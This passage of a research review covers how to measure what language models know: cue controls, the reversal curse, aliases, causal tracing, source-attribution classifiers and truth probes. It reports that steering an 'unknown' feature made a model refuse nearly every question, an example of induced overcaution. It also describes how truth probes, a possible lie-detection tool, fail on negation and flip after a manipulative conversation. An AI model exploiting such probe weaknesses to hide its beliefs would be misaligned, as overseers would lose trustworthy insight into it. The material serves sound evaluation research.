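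Telling the models to trust their own knowledge when it conflicted with the prompt almost doubled how often they did so, and telling them to first write down what they knew raised the rate further. Even then, few models kept their own answer more than 60% of the time on scientific and factual questions. Cheng and colleagues counted a fact as known if the model answered a multiple-choice question about it correctly, so some of these answers were probably guesses.

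When a prompt added irrelevant information and asked GPT-4o to combine it with its own knowledge, the model replied "unknown" to 50.4% of one set of factual questions, which guessing can't explain. The figure fell to 13.5% when the prompt told the model to rely on its own knowledge, and to 0.5% when the prompt told it to write down that knowledge first. Most of the "unknown" replies therefore depended on how GPT-4o handled the task, and are little evidence of whether it had an answer.

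Irrelevant documents can thus serve as a control for the instruction. If a model ignores an irrelevant document when told to but repeats the answer in a false one, the false answer is influencing it. If it fails with both, the instruction doesn't work, and the evaluator should not use the result to estimate K.

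## Knowledge that appears only with the right cue

Most of the controls described so far guard against cues that supply an answer the model never stored. An evaluator who removes every helpful word can make the opposite error and conclude that a model lacks a fact it would have given with a different prompt.

### Available and accessible

Psychologists call information available if it is in memory, and accessible if a person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) drew this distinction in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. In their experiment, high-school students heard lists of up to 48 words arranged by category, along with the category names. Students who saw the category names again at the test recalled more words than those given only a blank sheet. When the blank-sheet group then received the names too, they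 recalled words they had just missed, so those words had been available but not accessible.

The category names mainly helped students recall words from categories they would otherwise have forgotten altogether. But a category name also makes guessing easier. Someone who sees "four-footed animals" may write "dog" without remembering it from the list.

Tulving and Thomson (1973), in *Encoding Specificity and Retrieval Processes in Episodic Memory*, showed that a weakly related word can be a better memory cue than a closely related one. Participants studied words next to weak associates, such as "cold" next to "ground". They then wrote down whatever came to mind for strong associates, such as "hot". They often produced the studied words, but failed to recognise most of them. When they saw the weak associates again, they recalled many of the words they had not recognised. According to the principle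 of encoding specificity, a cue works if the person stored it together with the item. For a language model, the nearest equivalent of such a cue is the text that surrounded a fact in training.

### Facts learned in one direction

A model's ability to recall a fact can depend on the order of words in the training text. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities, such as one saying that the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" is Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases, always with the description before the name. The model gave the right name 96.7% of the time when the question contained the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when the question contained the name.

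For a second group of celebrities, the training sentences put the name before the description, and the model never produced the right name when given the description. It also gave the right name no higher probability than a random name from the training data. Models can reverse such a sentence when it is in the prompt, so the failure was not one of logic.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real people. It named the parents of celebrities 79% of the time, which gave Berglund and colleagues 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When asked for each parent's child, it gave the right name at least once in ten attempts for only 33% of the pairs. It named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private people, but base models from Meta's first Llama family were also much better at naming parents than children.

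Changing how a model is trained can reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on one reversal task for GLM, which was trained to fill in gaps in text, and 0% for Llama. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both its original and reversed order, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' answers to reversed questions.

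It is harder to tell whether a model has stored the reversed fact. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 could answer direct questions about 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, and reversed questions about 74%. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models they tested and about equally hard for the other four. They conclude that the models had stored the link in both directions but could not always recall it.

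The multiple-choice result has another explanation. Suppose the question asks which band Bobby Paterson formed with three former members of Friends Again, and one option is Love and Money. A model that has learned only "Love and Money was formed by Bobby Paterson" can use the option as a cue to retrieve the fact in its original order, so it needs no reversed link. Wikipedia facts may also have appeared in both orders in the training text, unlike the invented facts about Hawthorne.

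### One person, several names

A model may also know a fact under one name and not another. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) changed only the subject's name in each question, so the answer stayed the same. They took the names from Wikipedia redirects, which send readers from one title to another, such as from "NYT" to "The New York Times". Their dataset, RedirectQA, pairs 14,672 facts with 15,888 alternative forms of the subject's name.

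All 13 models tested got some facts right under one name and wrong under another. Aliases and abbreviations mattered most, common errors such as misspellings generally came next, and changes of spelling, accents or punctuation mattered least. Initials were especially difficult, and long versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they kept more useful words.

In a preliminary test on other questions, Pythia-12B answered correctly under one name and incorrectly under the other for 23.7% of 14,489 pairs of names. The published counts imply that when the model was right under the Wikipedia title, it was wrong under the other name about 40% of the time. When it was wrong under the title, it was right under the other name about 8% of the time.

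Some of those rescues may be guesses. Pythia-12B said that José García Castro played baseball but that Pepillo II, the same man, played soccer. The second answer is correct, but "Pepillo II" also sounds like a soccer player's nickname. Some of the failures may come from not knowing an alias. The model called David Guetta a DJ but Jack Back an actor, perhaps because it never learned that Jack Back is one of Guetta's pseudonyms. When Nishida and colleagues asked Pythia-12B whether pairs of names referred to the same thing, it scored 52.2%, where chance is 50%. A base model may handle such yes-or-no questions badly, and the result leaves open whether it lacked access to the fact or did not know the alias.

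Some evidence suggests that different names lead to the same stored fact. For Wikipedia titles, accuracy correlated with how often the training text mentioned the person or thing under any name, even after controlling for how often the title itself appeared, though the correlations were only 0.10 to 0.20. The title's own frequency added almost no information about accuracy after controlling for total mentions.

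### Answers a model can rank but does not give

An answer may be so unlikely that a model never produces it, even though other evidence from the same model favours it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, call this hidden knowledge. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they collected 1,000 answers from the model and added the right one if it was missing. They then scored every answer in several ways and calculated

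ranking score = (right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all right–wrong pairs).

One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. The model scored two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The table omits two of the wrong answers.

| What the score measures | Volvo Buses (right) | Volvo (right) | BMW (wrong) | BMW Group (wrong) | Ranking score |
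|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | About 0 | 0.012 | 0.761 | 0.001 | 3/8 |
| Probability of "True" when asked if the answer is right | 0.980 | 0.926 | 0.941 | 0.980 | 5/8 |
| Output of a truth probe | 0.465 | 0.080 | 0.024 | 0.065 | 8/8 |

A truth probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, here to tell right answers from wrong ones. Across all the questions, the probe's ranking score was on average 40% higher, in relative terms, than the best score from the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Google's Gemma and 14% for Meta's Llama. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Under stricter conditions, the figure was 7.2%.

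The size of the effect depends partly on what the classifier learned in training. The Volvo example is weak evidence because the right answers share a word with the question, and a classifier trained partly on manufacturers could learn to favour such answers. Gekhman and colleagues kept the tested facts out of the classifier's training data, so it couldn't memorize them, but it could still learn a general pattern.

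The right answer can also rank first by luck. If a question has five wrong answers, a random ranking has a one-in-six chance of putting the right answer first. Ranking first is much stronger evidence that the model knows the answer when there are hundreds of different wrong answers.

### How large is the gap between storage and recall?

Calderon and colleagues compared the facts a model could supply after a Wikipedia passage (encoded) with those it could give in reply to short questions (known). This let them measure the gap without looking inside the models. The last column counts facts that a model knew either directly or with reasoning.

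| Model | Encoded | Known without reasoning | Known with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Obscure facts were harder to recall even when the models had encoded them. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 99.5% from the most-read fifth. It could directly recall 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least-read pages and 84.6% of those from the most-read pages.

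The different standards for encoding and knowledge exaggerate the gap between them. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test independently, it would appear to encode 1 − 0.1², or 99%, of the facts and to know 0.9⁴, or 66%. These figures are close to those for the strongest models, although in this example the passage gives no help. Results for the same fact are not independent, so the true distortion is smaller. GPT-5's 82.9% on direct questions alone is a fairer comparison with its encoding rate, and by that measure the model still could not reliably produce a substantial share of the facts it encodes.

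### Why reasoning can help with a simple fact

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found in *Thinking to Recall* that reasoning helped three models answer questions about single facts, even though such questions, unlike arithmetic, have no steps to work through. They compared each model with reasoning switched on and off, and measured the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in up to 100 attempts. For Qwen3-32B on one set of questions, reasoning nearly doubled that share at higher attempt counts.

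More varied guessing could also raise this measure, since a model that tries more answers is more likely to include the right one. Calderon and colleagues tested that explanation by checking how consistently models were right across eight attempts. In most models trained to reason, reasoning also increased the share of questions they got right nearly every time, which more varied guessing alone would not do. In the Gemma models, which reasoned only because the prompt told them to, reasoning made at least one right answer more likely but reduced consistency.

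Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. First-attempt accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another set. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its reasoning mode. Longer filler helped up to a point and then reduced performance.

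The filler contained no information about the question, so it could not reveal the answer. But a model could use the extra computation either to retrieve a fact or to make a better guess.

The content of the reasoning helped as well. The researchers extracted the facts that the model had mentioned, deleted any that linked the answer to the question, and gave the rest back to the model. These facts helped more than filler of similar length. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model answered "Jitari Malla" without reasoning. It correctly answered Birendra when given a list of the first nine kings, but named the seventh king when given filler.

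The researchers call this factual priming and compare it with spreading activation in human memory. But the list also narrows the choice, because a model that knows the names of several Nepalese kings can use the list to rule out nine of them. The filter could also leave the right answer in the list if no statement linked it to the question. Contextual entrainment could then make that answer more likely.

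Reasoning can also produce misleading cues. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when all the checked facts in the reasoning were true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Harder questions probably produced more errors in both the reasoning and the answers. The difference was much smaller, but still present, when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

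Training a model to reason better about trivia doesn't show how the reasoning helps. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, rewarded OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B for correct answers and raised its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 60.1% to 70.0%. In many of the newly correct cases, the model reached the answer earlier instead of reasoning more deeply, and Ma and Hewitt remark that it sometimes seemed just to guess more accurately.

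In *From Storage to Access*, Ying, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the source of the improvement. One model wrote extra facts, and a second model, kept fixed during training, used them to answer questions. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this raised accuracy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, from 32.7% to 40.9%. Because only the added facts changed, they must have caused the improvement. But the first model was rewarded when the second answered correctly, so it could learn to write a correct guess into the added facts. The result therefore doesn't show that the first model had recalled what it wrote.

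### The matched-cue test

Some cues help a model retrieve a fact it has stored, while others make the answer likely even for a model that never learned it. To tell them apart, an evaluator can give the same cue for real facts and for matched invented ones.

The composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti was born in Florence. An evaluator might ask a model where he was born, add that he worked at the imperial court in Vienna, and check whether the model then answers "Florence". The evaluator would next ask the same question, with the same cue, about an invented composer with an equally Italian name, and again count "Florence" as right. The answer for the invented composer can come only from cues, as it does for PRISM's invented subjects. A sentence about the Medici, who once ruled Florence, would probably favour "Florence" for both composers.

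The evaluator repeats this for many facts. Let A be the accuracy on real facts, g the accuracy on invented ones, and R the share of real facts the model retrieves. If the model guesses equally well about real facts that it cannot retrieve, then

A = R + (1 − R)g, so R = (A − g) / (1 − g).

A second control uses a model that never saw the real facts. The figures here are invented.

| Prompt | Real facts | Invented facts | Real facts, model that never saw them | R |
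|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 31% | 8% | 8% | 25% |
| Helpful cue | 55% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| Revealing cue | 70% | 60% | 60% | 25% |

The revealing cue produces the highest accuracy without increasing retrieval, while the helpful cue doubles retrieval but hardly improves guesses. Subtracting accuracy on the invented facts from accuracy on the real ones gives 23 points without a cue and 10 with the revealing cue, which would wrongly suggest that the cue reduced the model's knowledge. The difference shrinks because a cue cannot improve an answer that the model would have got right anyway.

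Testing the second model shows whether the real and invented facts are equally easy to guess. Suppose it scored 25% on the real facts with the helpful cue, while both models scored 10% on the invented ones. That would mean the real facts are easier to guess, and the better estimate of R would be (0.55 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or 40%. For recent facts, an older model can be this control, although it may also be worse at using the cue.

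*NumLeak* (Kotawala, 2026) came close to running such a test. GPT-5.4 gave a plausible number for 96.7% of questions about financial series that did not exist, so a plausible number alone was no evidence of memory. But Claude Opus 4.7's answers about monthly US stock market returns correlated at 0.99 with the published values.

Kotawala also trained copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on an invented monthly series and varied how often each value appeared. Kotawala then measured how often the right value had the highest probability among several candidates. Chance was 20%, and the share was 10% for values that never appeared in training, 13% after one appearance, 67% after five and 93% after 20. The prompts were the same throughout, so they cannot explain the rise. The result after five appearances varied widely between training runs.

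Cues that a model writes for itself need a stricter control. When a model reasons about Conti, it may recall other facts, such as where Conti's relatives lived, and could infer Florence from them without having stored the birthplace. Accuracy would then rise only on real facts, just as it would if the model had retrieved the birthplace. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models trained to reason had encoded but could not directly recall, and less than 20% of those they had not encoded. The difference supports retrieval as the explanation, but the models may also have known less about the subjects of the unencoded facts and so had less to infer from.

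A better comparison would use invented biographies. The evaluator would train a model on all of them but leave out the birthplaces of a randomly chosen half of the people. If reasoning helped equally with both halves, the model would be inferring birthplaces from the other details. If reasoning helped only with the people whose birthplaces were in the training data, the model would be retrieving those birthplaces.

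### Recall, recognition and ranking

Free generation resembles recall in people because the model has to produce the answer, while multiple choice resembles recognition because the prompt includes the answer. Ranking by probability also tests candidates chosen by the evaluator, but each candidate is scored separately, without the others in the prompt. Each method can overestimate or underestimate what the model knows.

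| Method | How it can miss a stored fact | How it can credit an absent one |
|---|---|---|
| Free generation | The wording does not lead to the fact, or a rival answer is slightly more likely | The name or template suggests the right answer |
| Multiple choice | A familiar wrong option or its position attracts the model | The model eliminates other options or follows a cue in their wording |
| Ranking by probability | The right answer is long, rare or phrased unusually | The right answer is more common than the other candidates |

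As in Orhan's experiments, testing only recall can miss weaker traces. In one of Kotawala's runs where each value appeared five times, the model ranked the right value first in 29 of 30 cases, but wrote only five of them when it had to produce the answer itself. When the right value did not rank first, the value for a neighbouring month usually ranked above it, so the model had stored the numbers better than their dates. A test with random numbers as alternatives would not have revealed that confusion.

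Tulving and Thomson's experiment showed that people can fail to recognize an item they can recall with a well-chosen cue. Similarly, an evaluator's choice of what to put in the prompt and what to score can affect whether a model's knowledge is detected. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on facts that gave a name first and then a description. When they prompted it with a description and ranked possible names, they found no trace of those facts. Prompting it with a name and ranking descriptions would probably have revealed many of them, since the model could produce half of the descriptions when given the name.

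## Evidence from inside the model: recall, copying and truth probes

The tests so far compare prompts with answers. Anyone who has a model's weights can also record its activations, the numbers it computes for each token while producing an answer. If a model recalls facts in one part of the network and guesses in another, its activations might differ between the two cases even when the answers are identical.

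A model computes its activations in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. Researchers who study factual recall often compare the feed-forward blocks to a memory, in which the last token of a person's name retrieves facts about that person.

### Tracing an answer to one place in the model

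Causal tracing tests this idea by damaging the prompt and then repairing one activation at a time. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022. For "Astrid Lindgren was born in", it works as follows:

1. Run the model normally, save its activations and note the probability of "Sweden".
2. Run it again after adding random noise to the name, which makes "Sweden" less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved activation at one token and layer.
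4. Measure how far the probability of "Sweden" recovers, then do the same for the other tokens and layers.

Saynova and colleagues divide the recovery by the probability that the noise removed:

recovery = (p_repaired − p_noisy) / (p_normal − p_noisy).

If "Sweden" has a probability of 0.80 normally, 0.10 with noise and 0.45 after one repair, the recovery is 0.35 / 0.70, or 50%.

Meng and colleagues found that the feed-forward blocks in the middle layers mattered most, at the last token of the subject's name, and concluded that these blocks recall facts about the subject. But they used the CounterFact prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and fewer than half of those are plausible cases of exact recall. Saynova and colleagues therefore traced PRISM's four scenarios separately, with 1,000 prompts for each.

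They also used attention knockout, a method from Mor Geva and colleagues (2023). It leaves the prompt intact but stops the last token from attending to chosen earlier tokens, in nine neighbouring layers at a time. If the probability of the answer falls, the prediction depended on information the last token got from those tokens in those layers. The table shows both sets of results for GPT-2 XL.

| Scenario | Where repairs helped most | Fall in probability without the subject | Fall without the other words |
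|---|---|---|---|
| Exact fact recall | Last token of the subject, middle layers | 80% | 15–45% |
| Heuristics recall | No single place | None | About 20% at most |
| Guesswork | Last token of the prompt, late layers | 40% | 50% |
| Generic language modelling | Last token of the prompt, late layers | 7% | 50% |

Only exact recall showed a clear peak in the middle layers at the subject. For heuristics, the evidence of late processing comes from a third method, the logit lens, which treats an intermediate result as the model's final output and checks which token would be most likely. With heuristics, the answer seemed to emerge from the feed-forward blocks at the last token. Tracing the two Llama 2 models supported the same conclusions as tracing GPT-2 XL.

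Saynova and colleagues then mixed 330 cases of exact recall with 340 of heuristics and 330 of guesswork. The average again peaked in the middle layers at the subject, although only about a third of the prompts were cases of exact recall. A peak in an average is therefore poor evidence that a model recalled any particular answer.

Sorting individual answers is harder. Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network to identify the scenario from the tracing results for a single prompt. It was right for 72 to 78% of prompts, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. This is encouraging, but all the subjects in the heuristics set were invented and all those in the exact-recall set were well known, so the network may have learned partly to tell familiar names from unfamiliar ones. A stricter test would include famous people whose birthplaces the model had not learned.

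The knockout result for heuristics is also hard to interpret. Saynova and colleagues suggest that blocking the subject made no difference because the model knew nothing about an invented person. But a model can hardly guess "Japan" from a Japanese-sounding name without using the name. Information from the name may have reached the last token through the words in between. The set also included guesses based on the template, and those guesses would not need the name.

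GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and Llama 2 from 2023. All the prompts were unfinished sentences that began with the subject. The pattern may not be identical for direct questions, because Elhelo and colleagues found that different weights can support different tasks for the same fact. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) notes that research has identified important components and stages of recall but still lacks a unified account of how stored knowledge becomes an answer.

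### Classifying the source of an answer

Causal tracing needs many runs of the model for each prompt. An approach that uses less compute is to train a classifier to predict, from the activations of one run, whether the answer came from the weights or the prompt. However, correct labels for training the classifier are difficult to obtain.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, used knowledge conflicts to label whether a model's answer came from its prompt or its weights. They first recorded the model's own answer to a question, whether or not it was true. They then chose an answer of the same type to which the model gave a very low probability, and stated it before repeating the question. A prompt might say that Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan and then begin the same sentence again. They labelled the source as the prompt if the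 model answered "Japan" and as the weights if it gave its original answer. They discarded all other answers.

They trained the classifiers on some kinds of relation and tested them on others, such as training on geography and testing on religion. The two labels were equally common, so chance accuracy was 50%. The highest accuracy was 87%, for Pythia-1.4B, using activations from the 15th layer at the words that expressed the relation. Because this was the best of many combinations of model, layer and token, it probably overstates what a classifier chosen in advance would achieve.

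As a control, Tighidet and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of the prompt's first token. These classifiers scored about 50%, which shows that they could not predict the label from the start of the subject's name. The check is limited because these models process text from left to right, so the first token's activations cannot reflect a false statement that comes later.

A more serious problem is that every prompt contained a conflict. The classifier may have detected whether the model was resisting a false statement, which is different from detecting where an answer comes from when there is no conflict. It may also have detected copying. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), which uses the same prompts, explains that their repetition is meant to trigger induction, a mechanism that continues a repeated sequence as it did before. An answer labeled "prompt" might then reflect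 little more than contextual entrainment.

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoided conflicts by making only one source available at a time. They took Wikipedia passages and tested whether a model could supply a name from each one without reading the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage, so the model had to recall it. If it couldn't, they left the name in, so the model had to read it. They then asked the model to complete a sentence with the name.

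This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models. The table gives the classifiers' scores as macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The last two rows compare the two teams' classifiers on prompts with conflicts, which Brink and colleagues had not used in training.

| What the classifier used | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The text alone, without activations | 0.663 | 0.667 | 0.675 |
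| Activations at the first token of the answer | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.912 |
| Conflicts: Tighidet and colleagues' classifier | 0.640 | 0.745 | 0.757 |
| Conflicts: Brink and colleagues' classifier | 0.771 | 0.806 | 0.793 |

The first row shows that the wording of the passages partly revealed the answer. Words such as "born in" were more common when the model had to read the name, and broad terms such as "countries" were more common when it had to recall the name. The activations added a great deal of information beyond the wording. Training on prompts without conflicts also worked better on prompts that contained them.

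Brink and colleagues report accuracy of 92 to nearly 100% on two other sets of questions, but a classifier could have scored 100% on both just by detecting whether a passage was present. Every question in one set came with a passage containing the answer, and none in the other set came with a passage.

Three further tests address this problem. When Brink and colleagues paired known facts with unrelated passages, the classifier still attributed 92% of the answers to the weights, so it wasn't just reacting to the presence of a passage. When the model knew the answer and also had a relevant passage, the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the passage, so it wasn't just detecting whether the model knew the fact. Finally, they placed the right answer in an unrelated passage. The classifier's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex version's score fell to 0.541, which is close to chance.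 Both classifiers relied partly on whether the answer appeared in the prompt.

Even that last test has uncertain labels. Because the passage was irrelevant, Brink and colleagues assumed that the model recalled the answer, but entrainment can make a word more likely wherever it appears, so some answers may have come partly from the passage. They cite evidence that stored and prompted information travel through largely separate attention heads and can both be present at once. A two-label classifier has to assign such a mixed answer to one source, but comparing the answer's probability with and without the passage can measure how much the passage contributed.

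### Signals that a name is familiar

A model may also represent whether it recognises a person or thing, separately from any particular fact about them. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for such signals in Google's Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many features, few of which are active at once. Some features responded to entities the model knew and others to entities it did not.

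The researchers then changed the strength of these features while the chat version of the model answered questions. Strengthening an "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every question, whatever the type of entity, including one about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening a "known" feature slightly reduced refusals, and in one example the model made up an answer. The researchers had found the features in the base model, so refusal training may have used a signal that already existed.

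These experiments resemble changing the criterion in an overclaiming test. Strengthening the "unknown" feature leaves the weights unchanged, so the refusal to discuss the basketball player isn't evidence that the model lacked the facts. A familiarity signal can also mislead by correctly marking a name as familiar when the model doesn't know the answer to the question. If a model recognises a composer but never learned the composer's birthplace, a strong "known" signal could lead it to guess "Florence" instead of saying that it doesn't know.

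An evaluator could use such a signal to measure recognition without questioning the model, but would still need equally plausible invented names for comparison. The evaluator would also need to check whether a paragraph about an invented composer in the prompt makes the name register as known. If it does, the signal measures familiarity from the prompt as well as from training.

### What a truth probe finds

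In a study of hidden knowledge, Gekhman and colleagues used a truth probe to find right answers that a model never gave. Researchers have disagreed about whether such probes detect what a model believes ever since the first ones appeared.

In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to train a probe without telling it which statements are true. Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), gives a model pairs of opposite statements, such as the same question answered "yes" and "no". The probe assigns each statement a probability of being true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, give the quantity that training minimises, which for one pair is

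loss = (1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposites. The second is small only if the probe assigns a low probability to at least one of the statements. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 0.9 and 0.9 give 1.45.

The method is appealing because the probe cannot simply learn a human's labels, but truth is not the only property that one statement in a pair has and the other lacks. For example, many people wrongly believe that bats are blind. A probe that tracked common opinion could assign 0.9 to "Bats are blind" and 0.1 to "Bats are not blind", and its loss would be as low as if it had tracked the truth. As Schouten and colleagues report, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that for any CCS probe, an arbitrary probe exists with an identical loss.

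Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann made a similar objection in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They also repeated earlier experiments, including those of Burns and colleagues, and found that the probes failed on negated versions of the statements, even when the training data included negated statements. A probe that rates "Paris is in France" as true but can't rate "Paris is not in France" as false has probably learned something other than truth.

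The best evidence on the other side comes from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who trained probes on simple, uncontroversial statements and found that the probes also worked on other topics and sentence structures. When they shifted a model's activations in the direction a probe had identified, the model became more likely to call a false statement true. The direction therefore affected the model's judgements and was not merely associated with them. The experiment doesn't show whether the direction represents what the model believes or what an assistant is supposed to call true.

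Later work suggests that the failure on negation depends partly on which layer researchers probe. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained a separate probe for each layer of four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They paired true statements with false ones and measured how often each probe scored the true statement higher, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means the probe is always wrong.

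In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" were nearly perfect on similar sentences from the fourth layer onwards. On negated sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0, so they consistently classified true statements as false. Probes from the middle layers did well on both kinds. The early probes seem to detect whether the city matches the country and ignore the "not", much as BERT completed both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly".

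Even at layer 25 of 32, a probe trained on sentences about whether two cities were both in a country scored only 0.57 on sentences that required counting the cities in a list of five. A probe trained on the counting sentences at the same layer scored 0.82. Truth probes are therefore more credible for single facts than for statements a model has to work out.

### Wording and premises

A truth probe can also depend on the prompt around a statement. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on statements alone and on the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the two sets of probes found almost unrelated directions, and a probe trained on bare statements sometimes failed badly when the question was present. Different wordings of the question produced similar directions. Probes trained on simple sums worked slightly better on facts about cities when the question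 came before both the sums and the facts.

A premise, unlike the question, adds information about the statement. Schouten and colleagues put premises before statements and measured how much a probe's output changed. In one example, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there, and the statement is that New York's shortest day is in June. The premise effect is p(h; q) − p(h), where p(h) is the probability the probe gives a statement h alone and p(h; q) is the probability it gives h after a premise q.

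They trained several kinds of probe on Llama 2 and another open model, OLMo. One probe for Llama 2 7B, trained on school science statements without premises, gave statements an average probability of 0.50 on their own, 0.78 after supporting premises and 0.24 after contradicting premises. These shifts are reasonable, but unrelated premises also changed the output about 0.9 times as much as relevant ones on average, and strings of random characters changed it about as much as relevant premises did. For a similar probe trained on statements with premises, the two ratios fell to between 0.5 and 0.6.

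These results resemble those Kassner and Schütze found with misprimes. Relevant premises consistently moved the probe's output in the right direction, so the probe was responding to their meaning. Random characters also affected the output, though they had no meaning to justify the change, and a study that used only relevant premises would have missed this. Instruction tuning also made OLMo more likely to represent an asserted premise as true, even when this conflicted with its own assessment.

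A premise can change the direction of a truth signal as well as its strength. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) calculated the difference between a model's activations for true and false completions, both with and without a passage in the prompt. They then measured the angle between the two differences. An angle of zero would mean the passage had not changed the direction.

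In four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, the angle was close to 90 degrees in the early layers and fell sharply by the middle layers, but never reached zero. It was consistently larger for passages that contradicted a model's stored answers than for passages that agreed with them. The passages came from Xie and colleagues' experiments on knowledge conflicts. The contradicting passages averaged 82 words and the agreeing ones 51, so length may account for some of the difference.

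### A conversation that reverses a probe

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2026) provides the most striking evidence that truth probes depend on the prompt. It tracks a probe's output as a conversation goes on. The main experiments used Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model.

They wrote questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?" and made "yes" and "no" correct equally often, so that a probe could not succeed by preferring one word. They gave the model each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded its activations as it read the answer. This showed how the model represented both answers, including the one it would not have given. They trained the probe on 90% of the general questions and tested it on the other 10%.

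To summarise a set of questions, they calculated a margin score:

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)].

Here a⁺ is the right answer to question q, and a⁻ is the wrong one. The probe's score for an answer is φ, with higher values meaning "more factual". Suppose the probe gives "No" a score of 3 and "Yes" a score of −2 for the question about sound. That question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3 instead, and the probe now rates the wrong answer as more factual.

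Lampinen and colleagues first tested the probe with a simple game. They told the model that it was "opposite day" and gave two examples of reversed answers, including one that said all the Fortune 500 companies were in Antarctica. The margin for held-out questions became negative. An ethics probe trained in the same way also reversed. The original probes may therefore have tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the correct one.

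To rule out this explanation, they trained a new probe on questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, always labelling answers by whether they were actually true. This probe had to rely on a signal that stayed the same when the game reversed the expected answers. They used it in all the later experiments on conversations.

They then replayed two written conversations to the model as if it had taken part in them. In one, which came from earlier research, a user and a chatbot discuss whether the chatbot is conscious. In the other, the chatbot describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. At several points, the researchers measured the margin for general questions and for questions about the conversation's topic. In both conversations, it stayed roughly the same for general questions but became negative for questions about the topic.

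The model's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows the share of questions it answered correctly. Lampinen and colleagues counted a denial as correct for the questions about consciousness, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. That is open to dispute, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
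|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | Not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% |

When the model gave wrong answers about chakras, the probe also failed to identify the right ones, so it was no better than the answers at showing what the model had stored. The model had answered most of the chakras questions correctly before the conversation, and its weights had not changed since.

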